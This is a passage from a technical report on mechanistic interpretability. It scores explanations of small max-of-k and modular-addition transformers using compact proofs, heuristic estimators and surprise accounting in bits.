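The proofs extend well to longer inputs. Gross and colleagues applied them to another 604 transformers, which find the largest of 5, 10 or 20 tokens. With the same 64 possible values per token, the cubic proof guarantees average accuracy of 94.1% for 5 tokens, 91.4% for 10 and 88.4% for 20. For 20 tokens, it takes about 2²⁹ operations and finishes in under two minutes, while checking every sequence would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations.

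Extending the method to other designs is harder, because a person must write a new general argument for each model and task. Later work has done so for networks that learn group operations and modular addition. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to automate writing the argument. A *crosscoder* is a second network, trained to use one shared list of features to describe the internal activity of many layers of a model. If a procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof, nobody would need to write a new argument for each model that has one.

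The proof follows the error from layer to layer. If the crosscoder's description of one layer is wrong by at most ε, and the next layer can magnify differences by a factor of at most K, then

next error ≤ K × ε + new error,

where the new error is the mismatch that appears in that layer even if its input is described perfectly. With K = 2, an error in the first layer could be 1,024 times larger ten layers later (own calculation, with a made-up K). Unlike the remainder in the QK table, which compounds across four matrices, this error compounds across the whole depth of the model.

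Part of the new error arises because several features act on the same neuron. The researchers measured this interaction in a 33-million-parameter language model that writes simple stories. On average, the strongest feature at a neuron accounted for 30% of the total feature strength there. Training the crosscoder with a penalty on interactions raised this to 80%, but made its description of the model's activity about 20% less accurate. The penalty made the bounds informative for individual layers of neurons, but the guarantee for the whole model is still uninformative. The researchers expect better bounds to require longer proofs.

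Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024), a set of slides on the max-of-k work, lists the same two problems for larger models: noise, and error that grows exponentially with the number of layers. The slides suggest addressing noise by training the model further, sampling, or using heuristic arguments. The last two would give up the guarantee that makes the result a proof.

### Why length and tightness cannot be added

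Unlike the two terms of total surprise, proof length and tightness have no common unit. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also keeps them separate, treating compact proofs as a test of both an explanation's simplicity and its accuracy.

The sub-cubic proof takes about 31 million fewer operations than the cubic proof, but the accuracy it guarantees is 25 percentage points lower. The method doesn't determine whether that is an improvement. One proof is clearly better than another only if it is at least as good on both length and guaranteed accuracy. For example, the sub-cubic proof is shorter than the version with a simplified QK table and gives a tighter bound.

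A proof with 2²¹ operations does not have a surprise of 21 bits, because the exponents in the table measure work rather than coincidence. Multiplying out the four matrices in the remainder adds many operations to a proof but no surprise to an explanation, since the result follows from weights that the explanation has already described. Conversely, checking that the diagonal entry is the largest in nearly every row of the OV table takes only about 4,000 comparisons, but that pattern would be an extraordinary coincidence in a random table.

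The looseness of a bound also doesn't measure surprise. A guarantee of 0.702 means that the proof hasn't ruled out the network being wrong on up to about 30% of sequences, not that someone who understands the proof should expect that error rate. A heuristic explanation of the same model from ARC approximates the errors instead of bounding them, and gives estimates much closer to the true accuracy. Calculating remaining surprise requires an estimate of that kind, together with a probability for each answer.

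## What would an explanation of the max-of-k transformer score in bits?

A compact proof gives a lower bound on a transformer's accuracy, but calculating the remaining surprise requires a best guess. Gabriel Wu's *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024) describes how to make such a guess for a transformer that finds the largest of ten tokens, but does not convert the explanation into bits. For the four-token version, Gross and colleagues published enough measurements to estimate the total roughly in bits. That total depends mostly on whether the explanation covers the network's accuracy or its answer to every input.

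### Following distributions through the network

Wu's network has the same design as the four-token one and chooses among 64 tokens, numbered 1 to 64. It has 8,512 weights (own calculation). Wu estimates its *soft accuracy*, the average probability that the network gives to the right answer. The network computes these probabilities by exponentiating its logits and dividing each result by their total. Wu considers only sequences of ten different tokens. These make up 48% of all ten-token sequences, and there are about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ of them (own calculation).

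The estimator represents each internal quantity's distribution over all sequences as ten numbers, without running the network on any sequence. It sorts the quantity's possible values, divides them into ten equally likely bins and keeps the average of each bin. To apply a function, it applies the function to the ten averages and sorts the results. To combine two quantities, it assumes they are independent, computes all 100 combinations, sorts them and averages them in groups of ten.

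An example with two bins shows what this loses. Suppose one quantity has bin averages of 1 and 3, and another has 0 and 10. The four possible sums are 1, 3, 11 and 13, which the estimator would store as 2 and 12. The overall average is still right, but the lowest value has risen from 1 to 2 and the highest has fallen from 13 to 12.

The calculation starts by fixing the largest token and the last token. The other tokens are equally likely to be any of the smaller ones, so the estimator can take the distribution of their attention scores from the QK table. It converts the scores into shares of attention, averages over the possible last tokens, and works out a distribution for each of the 64 logits. It uses these distributions to calculate the average probability of the right answer for that largest token. Finally, it averages over all the largest tokens, weighted by how often each occurs.

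### Where the estimate assumes independence

The largest token's share of the attention is

X / (X + Y₁ + … + Y₉),

where X is its exponentiated score and the Ys are those of the other nine tokens. Wu treats all ten as independent. They are not quite, because the tokens in a sequence are all different, so one that has already appeared cannot appear again.

Each logit is a sum of four terms: the contribution of the largest token, the contributions of the other nine, the direct path, and a constant for the last position. Wu treats these terms as independent too, although the attention shares must sum to 1, so more attention on the largest token means less on the others. In the last step, which converts the logits into probabilities, Wu assumes that the logits are independent of one another.

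Wu also treats the share of attention each of the other nine tokens gets as independent of that token's effect on the logits, but both depend on which token it is. A token just below the maximum takes the most attention from it and also raises the logit of a wrong answer just below the right one. Ignoring that link makes mistakes look rarer than they are, so it would tend to make the estimate too high (own inference).

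### How close the estimates came

The estimator gave a soft accuracy of 0.99992 for a network that Wu had trained for longer than it needed, and the measured value was 0.99990. This match is weak evidence that the estimator is accurate, because guessing 1 would have been wrong by only 0.0001. If Wu measured this network on 10,000 inputs, as in the next test, the measurement could easily be wrong by more than the gap of 0.00002 (own calculation).

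Wu then ran a harder test on 100 damaged copies of the network, made by adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to every weight. The estimates were on average about 2.5 percentage points too high. Wu was "somewhat satisfied" with this and argued that the result was not cherry-picked, because the estimator has few settings and Wu had not adjusted them based on its performance. Using more bins consistently lowered the estimates, probably because wide bins average away the rare cases in which the network goes wrong.

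With n possible tokens, k positions and b bins, the estimator's running time grows in proportion to

n³ + n² log k × b² log b.

For this network that comes to about 5 million steps, ignoring constant factors, and it took about three seconds on Wu's computer. An average error of 2.5 points is no better than that of random sampling with 400 runs, which take about 3 million multiplications (own calculation). The estimator therefore has no clear advantage over sampling on the damaged copies.

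### The tally that Wu did not do

Wu lists surprise accounting as an open question. The budget would be the logarithm of the number of networks that training had to search through. Wu takes this logarithm to be roughly the number of parameters, but says it should be smaller if the network's behaviour is not sensitive to the parameters' exact values. Wu had not done the accounting but strongly suspected that the argument exceeded its budget.

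Counting the table entries supports the suspicion (own calculation). The estimator reads three tables of 4,096 entries and some smaller ones for position, about 13,600 numbers in total. The model has only 8,512 weights, so even one bit per entry would exceed a budget of one bit per weight.

As a remedy, Wu suggests predicting the distribution of a result, then switching to a better distribution and counting the bits needed for the switch, without recording every individual value. The number of bits is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Suppose the estimator assigns each of 1,000 signs a 50% chance of being positive, and 90% of them are positive. Recording every sign would take 1,000 bits. Switching to a distribution that is 90% positive takes 0.53 bits per sign, or 531 bits in total, but does not specify which signs are negative (own calculation).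 Wu did not know whether this would save enough bits.

No later tally for a max-of-k transformer has appeared. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) calls learned networks a key open challenge and suggests finding their structure will probably require access to the training process.

### What the four-token mechanism costs

We calculated the rest of the figures here by applying ARC's rules for counting bits to the measurements that Gross and colleagues published for their four-token networks. Some of those measurements are averages over all 151 networks, and others are typical values from the one network they examined most closely. The resulting tally is for a typical network of this kind, and none of its figures is exact.

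The network outputs one of 64 answers for each of 64⁴ = 16,777,216 sequences. An observer with no explanation gives each answer a probability of 1/64, so the surprise is 6 bits per sequence, or about 100.7 million bits in total.

At the other extreme, an explanation could give the observer all the weights. There are 8,320 of them at 32 bits each, or 266,240 bits in total. The observer can then calculate everything the network does, so no surprise remains. Fewer bits are enough, because the network multiplies several matrices together, and multiplying one matrix by any invertible matrix and its neighbour by the inverse leaves the output unchanged. A scorer can use this freedom in three places to fix 1,024 numbers each time. That leaves 5,248 numbers, or 167,936 bits, for a network that gives the same outputs apart from rounding.

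An explanation based on the mechanism is far shorter. The network attends most to the largest token and copies it. In its barest form, this amounts to two facts:

- The attention scores of the 64 tokens are in order of size. There are 64! possible orders, so this costs log₂ 64!, or 296 bits.
- In the OV table, the diagonal entry is the largest of 64 in its row for about 57 tokens. Each row costs log₂ 64 = 6 bits, which makes 342 bits.

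These 638 bits specify which token gets the most attention and which answer that token favours, but not by how much, so an observer cannot use them to predict how often the network is right. An observer who knew only the order of the scores might expect the four tokens to get almost equal attention.

Specifying the sizes of the scores as well as their order roughly doubles the number of bits. The scores cover a range of about 64 steps, where a step is the average difference between the scores of neighbouring tokens. Giving each score to the nearest tenth of a step takes log₂ 640, or 9.3 bits, which comes to 597 bits for all 64. The order can be read off the scores, so these 597 bits replace the 296 needed for the order alone, an increase of 301 bits.

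The size of the margins in the OV table also adds to the surprise. The diagonal entry is on average 21.7 logits above the others in its row, which typically lie between 7 and 43 logits below it. If those other entries are normally distributed, their standard deviation is about 7.7, and a random entry would be at least 21.7 above the average only about once in 400 draws. That is 8.7 bits of surprise per row, compared with 6 for being the largest entry, and the difference over 57 rows is 154 bits.

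The explanation so far also assumes that the scores are the same for every last token. Checking their order separately for each of the 64 possible last tokens would add 18,944 bits. Using the main pattern in the QK table's singular value decomposition takes fewer bits. Its row holds the 64 scores, and its column shows how strongly each last token applies them. The numbers in the column average 0.1243 and their squares must sum to 1, so they vary by about 11% around their average. Agreement that close adds 3.2 bits for each of 63 numbers, or 204 bits in total.

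| What the explanation includes | Bits |
|---|---:|
| Order of the 64 attention scores | 296 |
| 57 diagonal entries largest in their rows | 342 |
| **Bare mechanism** | **638** |
| Attention scores to a tenth of a step | 301 |
| Size of the margins in the OV table | 154 |
| Nearly the same scores for every last token | 204 |
| **Mechanism with sizes** | **1,297** |

### The price of "everything else is small"

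The mechanism also requires that the effects of position, the direct path and the rest of the QK table be too weak to interfere. This requirement is the hardest part to score in bits.

Weights usually start small, and training enlarges the ones the network uses. If the reference class consists of networks whose unused parts stay small, finding that they are small adds almost no surprise. The total of 1,297 bits assumes this reference class.

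Suppose instead that in the reference class, all the patterns that make up the QK table are about equally strong. The table is a product of matrices with an inner dimension of 32, so 3,072 numbers are enough to describe it, and the main pattern uses 127 of them. The other 2,945 would have to be about 100 times smaller than expected. At nearly 7 bits each, they would add about 20,000 bits, 15 times as many as the rest of the explanation. Counting bits for the weak direct path in the same way would add thousands more, although the two counts would overlap because the tables share weights.

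### From the mechanism to an accuracy

The 1,297 bits are enough for a rough mechanistic estimate. The network is most likely to make a mistake when another token is exactly one below the maximum, which happens in 1,024,254 sequences, or 6.1% of the total. In most of these sequences, the other two tokens are small enough to ignore.

A token gets 3.44 times as much attention as the one below it, so the two large tokens get shares of 0.775 and 0.225. The right answer's lead over its neighbour is therefore

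0.775 × M₁ − 0.225 × M₂,

where M₁ is how much the larger token favours the right answer over its neighbour, and M₂ is how much the smaller token favours the neighbour over the right answer. Treat these as independent draws from a bell curve with an average of 21.7 and a standard deviation of 7.7. The lead then averages 11.9 logits with a standard deviation of 6.2, and it falls below zero 2.7% of the time.

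If the network is right on all other sequences, its error rate is 0.061 × 0.027, or about 0.17%. That gives an accuracy of 99.83%, while the true average is 99.92%. The estimate predicts twice as many mistakes as the networks make, and it leaves out the direct path and any mistakes on more widely spaced tokens. It may be partly luck that the estimate is this close to the true average, but it is much closer than the cubic proof's guarantee of 95.3%.

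### One accuracy figure or 16.8 million answers

Suppose first that the phenomenon is the network's accuracy, as in ARC's work on *AlgZoo*. The observer expects an error rate of 0.17%, but thinks the true rate could be up to ten times higher or lower, with every factor in that range equally likely. Learning the true rate to within 10% then carries about 4.5 bits of surprise. The total is about 1,300 bits, nearly all of it from the explanation itself.

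Now let the phenomenon be the network's answer to every sequence. "Right on every input" would be false, because the average network gets about 13,400 sequences wrong. The observer therefore has to learn which sequences those are and what the network answers instead. If e is the error rate, each mistake carries about

log₂(1/e) + 1.44 + log₂ 63 bits.

The first two terms locate the mistake, and the last specifies which of the 63 wrong answers the network gives. At an error rate of 0.08%, the three terms add up to 10.3 + 1.4 + 6.0 = 17.7 bits per mistake, or about 238,000 bits for all the mistakes. An observer who expects the estimated rate of 0.17% needs about 245,000 bits.

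| What the observer is given | Explanation cost | Left in the accuracy | Left in all the answers |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0 | 100.4 million | 100.7 million |
| Mechanism with sizes | 1,297 | about 5 | 245,000 |
| All weights, rewritten | 167,936 | 0 | 0 |
| All weights, as stored | 266,240 | 0 | 0 |

The figure of 100.4 million treats the sequences as independent guesses. If an observer instead considered every accuracy from 0 to 100% equally likely, learning the error rate to within 10% would give the observer only about 13 bits of surprise, and explanations as long as these could not lower the total.

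For the accuracy, the mechanism is by far the best explanation in the table, and it would still be the best if the scorer added the 20,000 bits for the small remainder in the QK table. For the full set of answers, a plain list of the rewritten weights is better, with a score of 168,000 bits compared with 246,000 for the mechanism. The mechanism removes more than 99.7% of the original surprise in both cases, but it leaves so many mistakes unexplained that they take more bits to describe than the whole network.

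The best explanation depends on how many sequences the phenomenon includes. The mechanism saves more bits than its description takes after about 220 random sequences. On the 384,000 sequences that each network saw in training, it leaves about 5,600 bits of surprise, for a total of 6,900 including its description, compared with 2.3 million bits with no explanation. Listing the weights gives a lower total than the mechanism only when the phenomenon covers more than about 11.4 million sequences, or two thirds of all possible sequences.

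The networks' accuracy also varies widely, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. That is almost twice the average error rate, so a few poor networks must account for a large share of the mistakes. Listing 1,000 mistakes for one network would take only about 21,000 bits. The mechanism and a list of mistakes together take fewer bits than the rewritten weights for any network with fewer than about 9,100 mistakes (just under 99.95% accuracy).

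A better understanding of the mistakes would also reduce the total. If they all occurred when another token was exactly one below the maximum, knowing this would save 4 bits per mistake, or about 54,000 in total. If the network's wrong answer were always the second-largest token, that would save another 80,000. The list of mistakes would shrink to about 103,000 bits, and the mechanism would again score fewer bits than the weights. Both patterns are guesses, but they show that a short description of when the network fails could save far more than the 1,297 bits needed to explain why it usually succeeds.

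### Would 1,300 bits count as full understanding?

ARC's criterion compares the total with the bits of optimisation, which nobody has measured for these networks. A total of 1,300 bits is far below the ceiling set by the size of the weights, but staying below that ceiling is a weak test. For the 10-parameter network, the ceiling was 320 bits, eight times the 40 bits that ARC considers a plausible match for the optimisation.

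Most of the bare mechanism seems necessary for such high accuracy. If the attention scores of two neighbouring large tokens were swapped, the network would attend more to the smaller one whenever they were the two largest in the sequence. The order hardly matters only for the lowest few tokens, and this accounts for about 12 of the 638 bits. The network also needs reasonably large steps and margins, but not the exact sizes that the longer explanation records. Under the same rules for counting bits, the optimisation is therefore probably between 600 and 1,300 bits, and the explanation could be up to twice as long as the criterion allows.

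If the scorer counts the bits for small components, both numbers rise, but not equally. In the network that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, the remainder of the QK table can shift the difference between two scores by at most 1.8, and the step between neighbouring tokens is about 7. The remainder could be nearly four times larger before it could reverse their order. That margin is about 2 bits for each of the 2,945 numbers, so roughly 6,000 of the 20,000 bits would describe precision that the network's accuracy did not require.

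## What does the explanation of a modular-addition transformer cost and save?

The max-of-k transformer has no ReLU neurons, so an explanation of it only has to cover attention and copying. A modular-addition transformer does most of its computation in a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. By early 2023 researchers could describe that layer's inputs and outputs. An explanation of how the layer turns one into the other followed in December 2024, and it uses two facts about each neuron that are of almost no use separately.

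The network takes two whole numbers, a and b, each from 0 to 58, and outputs the remainder when their sum is divided by 59. For 40 and 30, the sum is 70, so the answer is 11. There are 59² = 3,481 possible pairs. The network scored here was trained on 80% of them and answers all 3,481 correctly, unlike the max-of-k transformers, which get some inputs wrong.

### Adding on a circle

The 59 numbers can be placed on a circle so that each step from one number to the next is k/59 of a full turn, where the whole number k is the *frequency*. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles, and the sum wraps round at 59 automatically. Frequencies k and 59 − k give mirror images of the same circle, so there are only 29 distinct frequencies.

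The network gives each possible answer c a score close to

cos(w(a + b − c)), where w = 2πk/59.

The right answer scores 1 and every other answer scores lower. One frequency is not enough in practice, because the right answer's two neighbours on the circle score 0.994, and a little noise could put either of them ahead. Adding the scores from several frequencies solves this, because a wrong answer that is close on one circle is usually far away on another. The network described below uses frequencies 12, 18, 21 and 22. With equal weights, the right answer scores 4 and the best wrong answer scores 1.89 (own calculation).

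### The clock and the pizza

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this use of circles in a transformer that adds modulo 113. They were studying *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later learns to answer new ones correctly. Their network used five frequencies. For each of 433 of its 512 neurons, a single frequency explained at least 85% of the variation. When they removed all the other frequencies from the logits, leaving only the five, the network's loss (its training error) fell by 70%, so the removed frequencies were not helping.

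In their account, the network multiplies sines and cosines and combines them with the school identity

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.

Later writers call this the *clock* algorithm because it adds angles the way a clock adds hours. The 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes these networks as having learned trigonometric identities.

The clock needs something that multiplies, and attention can do that. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, fixed the attention so that it always weighted both numbers equally, and the network learned a different method. It averages the two points on the circle, which gives a point inside the circle, and works out which slice that point lies in, as if the circle were a pizza. Its scores have an extra factor:

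|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

The factor is the average point's distance from the centre. If a and b are almost opposite, the average point lies near the centre and the slice is hard to identify. The pair 0 and 27 has a factor of 0.027 at frequency 12, but its factors at frequencies 18, 21 and 22 are 0.73, 0.34 and 0.98, so the other circles still separate the answers (own calculation). Zhong and colleagues' network got 32.8% of pairs right when they kept only one circle and 91.4% when they kept three.

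Both groups checked the layer of neurons by running it on every pair of inputs. Nanda and colleagues found that over 90% of the variation in its output matched the sines and cosines of w(a + b). This establishes what the layer computes, but the result is a table, which saves nothing under surprise accounting. The method would also be useless for a network with too many inputs to list.

### A sum that approximates an integral

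*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) explains how the layer does this in a pizza-type network. It describes each neuron's weights with two waves, one for how the neuron responds to the numbers it reads and one for how it affects the 59 logits. Each wave has a frequency and a *phase*, the angle by which the wave is shifted.

For nearly every neuron, the input and output waves have the same main frequency. For most neurons, that frequency accounts for over 96% of the variation in the input and over 98% in the output. The output phase is almost exactly twice the input phase, with an average mismatch of about 0.02 radians at frequency 12 and 0.01 at the other three frequencies (own calculation from the published errors).

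A neuron with input phase φ therefore contributes

ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ)

to the logit for answer c, multiplied by the pizza factor, which is the same for every neuron at that frequency. The phases spread out over the whole circle. Adding up many such neurons is like adding up thin rectangles under a curve, and the total approaches an integral:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a + b − c)),

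where φ runs over the full circle. To see why, write θ for w(a + b)/2 + φ. The second cosine becomes cos(2θ − w(a + b − c)), which splits into a cosine part and a sine part. The sine part cancels, because it takes opposite values at θ and −θ. What remains is cos(w(a + b − c)) times the integral of cos θ cos 2θ over the half circle where the ReLU is active, and that integral is 2/3.

The layer's doubled output phase doubles the angle the network represents, from w(a + b)/2 to w(a + b).

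This small example of the sum (own calculation) uses frequency 12, inputs 2 and 3, and only eight neurons, with phases 45° apart. Four of the neurons are inactive. The table shows how the other four contribute to the scores for the right answer, 5, and a wrong one, 7.

| Input phase | Neuron's output | Weight to answer 5 | Product | Weight to answer 7 | Product |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 90° | 0.05 | −0.99 | −0.05 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
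| 135° | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.34 |
| 180° | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 | −0.89 | −0.89 |
| 225° | 0.67 | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.46 | −0.31 |
| **Sum** | | | **0.95** | | **−0.80** |

Each neuron stands for a rectangle of width 2π/8, so the sums become 0.74 and −0.63, compared with 0.67 and −0.56 for the integral. With sixteen neurons, the score for the right answer is 0.675, about 1% above the integral's value. The pizza factor for this pair is 0.80 and multiplies all these scores.

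The answers 5 and 10 are nearly indistinguishable at frequency 12, because five steps of 12/59 of a turn come to just over one full turn. At frequency 18, they fall on almost opposite sides of the circle.

### What the error bounds cover

The integral has the same form for every pair of inputs, so Yip and colleagues could bound the layer's error without running the layer on any pair. They treat each neuron as a rectangle whose width comes from the neuron's weights and whose height is the curve's value at the neuron's phase. The curve never rises or falls faster than 2 units per radian, which limits how far it can be from the top of each rectangle. The bound is the sum of those limits plus a term for phases that are not exactly doubled.

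The work grows with the number of neurons (512) plus the number of possible answers (59). Running the layer on all 3,481 pairs takes about 456 million multiplications (own calculation).

| Frequency | 12 | 18 | 21 | 22 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Actual error, from running every case | 5% | 3% | 5% | 3% |
| Bound, without running any | 70% | 49% | 54% | 48% |

The percentages are relative to the average size of the integral. A bound below 100% carries some information, since guessing zero every time would be off by 100%. But these bounds are 14 to 16 times the actual errors at three of the frequencies and 11 times at the fourth. Most of the difference arises because the rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others, and the resulting errors partly cancel. Yip and colleagues could not find a quick way to include this cancellation in the bound, so their worst case ignores it,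 as do the compact proofs for max-of-k.

The bounds also apply only to the integration step. They do not guarantee any accuracy for the network, because the analysis leaves out some small contributions to the logits. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) does prove accuracy bounds for related networks, which combine rearrangements of five objects instead of adding numbers. The proof ran three times faster than a full check and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the models.

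### How well the account replicates

Yip and colleagues trained 150 more networks from different random starts. Of all 151 networks, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron, and another 27 had fewer than ten mismatched neurons. In 78 of those 100, the phases followed the doubling rule closely at every key frequency. The actual integration errors were below 0.1 for 295 of the 358 combinations of network and frequency.

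The evidence that the phases are evenly spread is weaker. In 54 of the 100 models, the average gap between neighbouring phases exceeded the standard deviation of the gaps. Random phases would pass this test roughly half the time, because their gaps have a standard deviation almost equal to the average (own calculation). The small integration errors are better evidence. The main network has about 116 neurons at frequency 12. With random phases and equal weights, the integration error for that many neurons would typically be around 30%, but the actual error is 5% (own calculation). The network's phases and weights must therefore balance better than chance, even if the gaps look irregular.

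The pizza formula explains 86% of the variation in the network's logits, while the clock formula, which lacks the pizza factor, explains 98%. The clock formula fits better because most neurons also respond weakly at twice their main frequency, with a phase of twice the main phase plus half a turn. This weak response helps the right answer most when the pizza factor is close to zero, which is where the pizza algorithm does poorly. As a result, a pizza network's logits look like a clock network's.

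### Shorter descriptions from 2025 and 2026

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) reports the same kind of neuron, close to a wave in a plus a wave in b, in the first layer of networks with constant, learned or no attention. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that all modular-addition networks use one abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders.

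Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, extended the account to multiplication modulo 113. Earlier work had reported that networks trained on this task need every frequency. Nguyen reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turns multiplication into addition, and found four key frequencies, with 96.9% of neurons tuned to a single frequency. One remark about the ordering replaces dozens of coincidences that an explanation in the original ordering would have had to list.

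*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the shortest formula, for networks whose neurons square their input instead of applying a ReLU. If the neurons cover every frequency equally and the phases balance, the logits take only a few values. With 59 numbers and a ≠ b, the right answer gets 28.5 units, the answers 2a and 2b get 13.75 each, and every other answer gets −1 (own calculation from the paper's formula). The formula then needs only one number, the size of the unit, to give all 205,379 logits. The network scored here is less regular because it uses only four of the 29 frequencies.

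Replacing ReLUs with squares is a more reasonable simplification than it seems. When He et al. replaced the ReLUs in a trained network with squares or absolute values, accuracy stayed at 100%. Replacing them with the identity function reduced accuracy to 4.1%, about chance level for their network. A ReLU's output is half its input plus half the input's absolute value, and only the absolute-value term remains when the phases balance.

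The most direct way to test a short description of a network is to rebuild the weights from it. Swaroop (2026) did this in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* for networks of 256 ReLU neurons that add modulo 97. Swaroop recorded a frequency and three phases for each neuron and replaced all the weights with perfect cosines. This reduced about 74,500 weights to 1,024 numbers (own calculation), and average accuracy on unseen pairs went from 99.98% to 99.96%.

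### What the two facts cost

None of these papers gives a total in bits. All the figures in the rest of this section were calculated for this report by applying ARC's surprise-accounting rules to the network that Yip and colleagues describe.

Without an explanation, an observer gives each of the 59 answers the same probability, so the surprise is log₂ 59, or 5.88 bits, for each pair and about 20,477 bits for all 3,481. Constant attention treats a and b alike, so the design almost forces the network to give (30, 40) the same answer as (40, 30). A scorer who counts no bits for that symmetry has 1,770 unordered pairs to explain and starts from 10,412 bits.

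The modular-addition transformer uses about 180,000 weights. Listing them takes 5.8 million bits, 280 times as many as listing the answers. For the max-of-k transformer, by contrast, listing the weights took fewer bits than listing the answers.

The reference class consists of networks in which every neuron has one input frequency and one output frequency, with random phases. The input side then adds almost nothing. Any frequency and phase would do, just as any gates would do in the top half of the Boolean circuit, provided that the output side fits. The charges are:

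- All the neurons read the numbers through the same embedding, so the choice of four key frequencies out of 29 counts once. There are 23,751 ways to choose, which is 14.5 bits.
- A neuron's output frequency matches its input frequency. With 29 possibilities this is 4.86 bits a neuron, or 2,487 bits for 512.
- A neuron's output phase is within 0.1 radians of twice its input phase. A random phase would be that close one time in 31, which is 4.97 bits a neuron, or 2,546 bits in total.

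If the observer checks only the frequencies, they know that each neuron's output is a wave of the right frequency, but not its phase. Over all possible phases, the neurons' contributions to the right answer's score average to zero, so the observer still gives each answer a probability of 1/59. Checking the frequencies therefore adds 2,502 bits to the explanation without making the answers any less surprising. Checking only the phases doesn't help either, because doubling a phase does nothing useful when the two waves have different frequencies.

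| What the observer has noticed | Explanation cost | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 0 | 20,477 | 20,477 |
| Frequencies match | 2,502 | 20,477 | 22,979 |
| Phases double | 2,546 | 20,477 | 23,023 |
| Both, in all 512 neurons | 5,048 | about 2 | 5,050 |

The pattern of NOT gates in the Boolean circuit behaved similarly, but it saved at least as many bits as it took to describe. Here each fact alone increases the total by about 2,500 bits, but together they reduce it by more than 15,000. If the symmetry is counted as taking no bits to describe, the same explanation roughly halves the total, from 10,412 bits to about 5,050.

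### Is it worth checking every neuron?

The figure of 2 bits in the table comes from a simple signal-to-noise model. Swaroop calculated that a neuron with matching frequencies and phases adds 0.135 to the right answer's logit on average, with a standard deviation of 0.48. One neuron's signal is 0.28 times its noise, and the network works because it adds up hundreds of neurons. A neuron with a random output phase adds nothing on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5.

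To keep the arithmetic short, give all 512 neurons a noise of 0.5 and treat the noise in the 59 logits as independent. If the observer has checked m neurons and assumes that the others are random, the right answer's average lead, measured in units of the noise, is

0.135m / (0.5 × √512) = 0.0119m.

The normal distribution then gives the chance that the right answer beats 58 wrong ones.

The model can be tested on networks that Swaroop built by hand from random cosines, with 97 possible answers. For 64, 128 and 256 neurons, it predicts accuracies of 38%, 70% and 95%, and Swaroop measured 37%, 75% and 98%.

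| Neurons checked | Explanation cost | Predicted accuracy | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0 | 1.7% | 20,477 | 20,477 |
| 128 | 1,273 | 24% | 7,161 | 8,434 |
| 192 | 1,902 | 50% | 3,503 | 5,405 |
| 256 | 2,531 | 75% | 1,416 | 3,947 |
| 320 | 3,161 | 91.5% | 445 | 3,606 |
| 384 | 3,790 | 98.0% | 103 | 3,893 |
| 512 | 5,048 | 99.96% | 2 | 5,050 |

The total is lowest when the observer checks about 320 neurons, or five in eight. Up to that point, each check removes more surprise than the 9.8 bits it adds. After that, the network is already likely to be right, so the remaining checks mostly confirm what the observer expects. If the symmetry adds no bits, there is less surprise to remove, and the total is lowest at about 270 neurons, where it is about 3,240 bits.

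The model underestimates the remaining surprise in one way and overestimates it in another. It averages over wrong answers, but with four frequencies the best wrong answer trails the correct one by only about half the average distance, so the last row should probably have tens of bits left instead of 2. It also treats the phases of the checked neurons as random, although the real phases balance better than random ones would. I trust the table's overall pattern more than any single entry.

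Checking the phases less precisely saves more bits than checking fewer neurons. A neuron whose output phase is off by some angle still contributes the cosine of that angle, which falls slowly at first. If the observer checks only that each phase is within 45° of its target, each phase adds 2 bits of surprise instead of 4.97, and the predicted signal falls by just 10%. The lowest total is then about 2,890 bits, at around 370 neurons. No single neuron needs to be precise, because hundreds contribute to the output. In the 10-parameter network, nothing else could make up for a mismatch, so each near-equality was worth checking to about 10 bits for 13,000 inputs.

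Matching the frequencies can also take fewer bits, because all the neurons write to the logits through one shared output matrix. The observer can note once, for another 14.5 bits, that this matrix carries only the four key frequencies. Each neuron's output frequency is then one of four, so matching it takes 2 bits instead of 4.86. This reduces the explanation of all 512 neurons from 5,050 bits to about 3,600. With the looser phases and a check on about 400 neurons as well, the total is around 1,800 bits.

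Including the weak response at twice the main frequency would make the explanation worse by this measure, even though the response is a real part of how the network works. It appears in about 84% of neurons, and checking its frequency alone would add over 2,000 bits, while including it could remove at most a few dozen.

### What the tally takes for granted

The reference class already assumes that each neuron has a single frequency. If each neuron's 59 input weights and 59 output weights were random instead, having 96% and 98% of their variation, respectively, in one frequency would be a coincidence of about 280 bits per neuron. For 512 neurons that is about 143,000 bits, seven times as many as the list of answers, so with random weights as the reference class, the explanation is much worse than no explanation.

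An analysis by He and colleagues of training from small random weights gives a reason to prefer the more favourable class. The frequencies within a neuron compete, and the one that starts with the best-aligned phases grows fastest and crowds out the rest, so training normally produces a single frequency per neuron. But the same analysis shows that the output phase drifts towards twice the input phase until the two line up. If the single frequency needs no bits because training produces it, the phase relation needs none either, and most of the 5,048 bits disappear.

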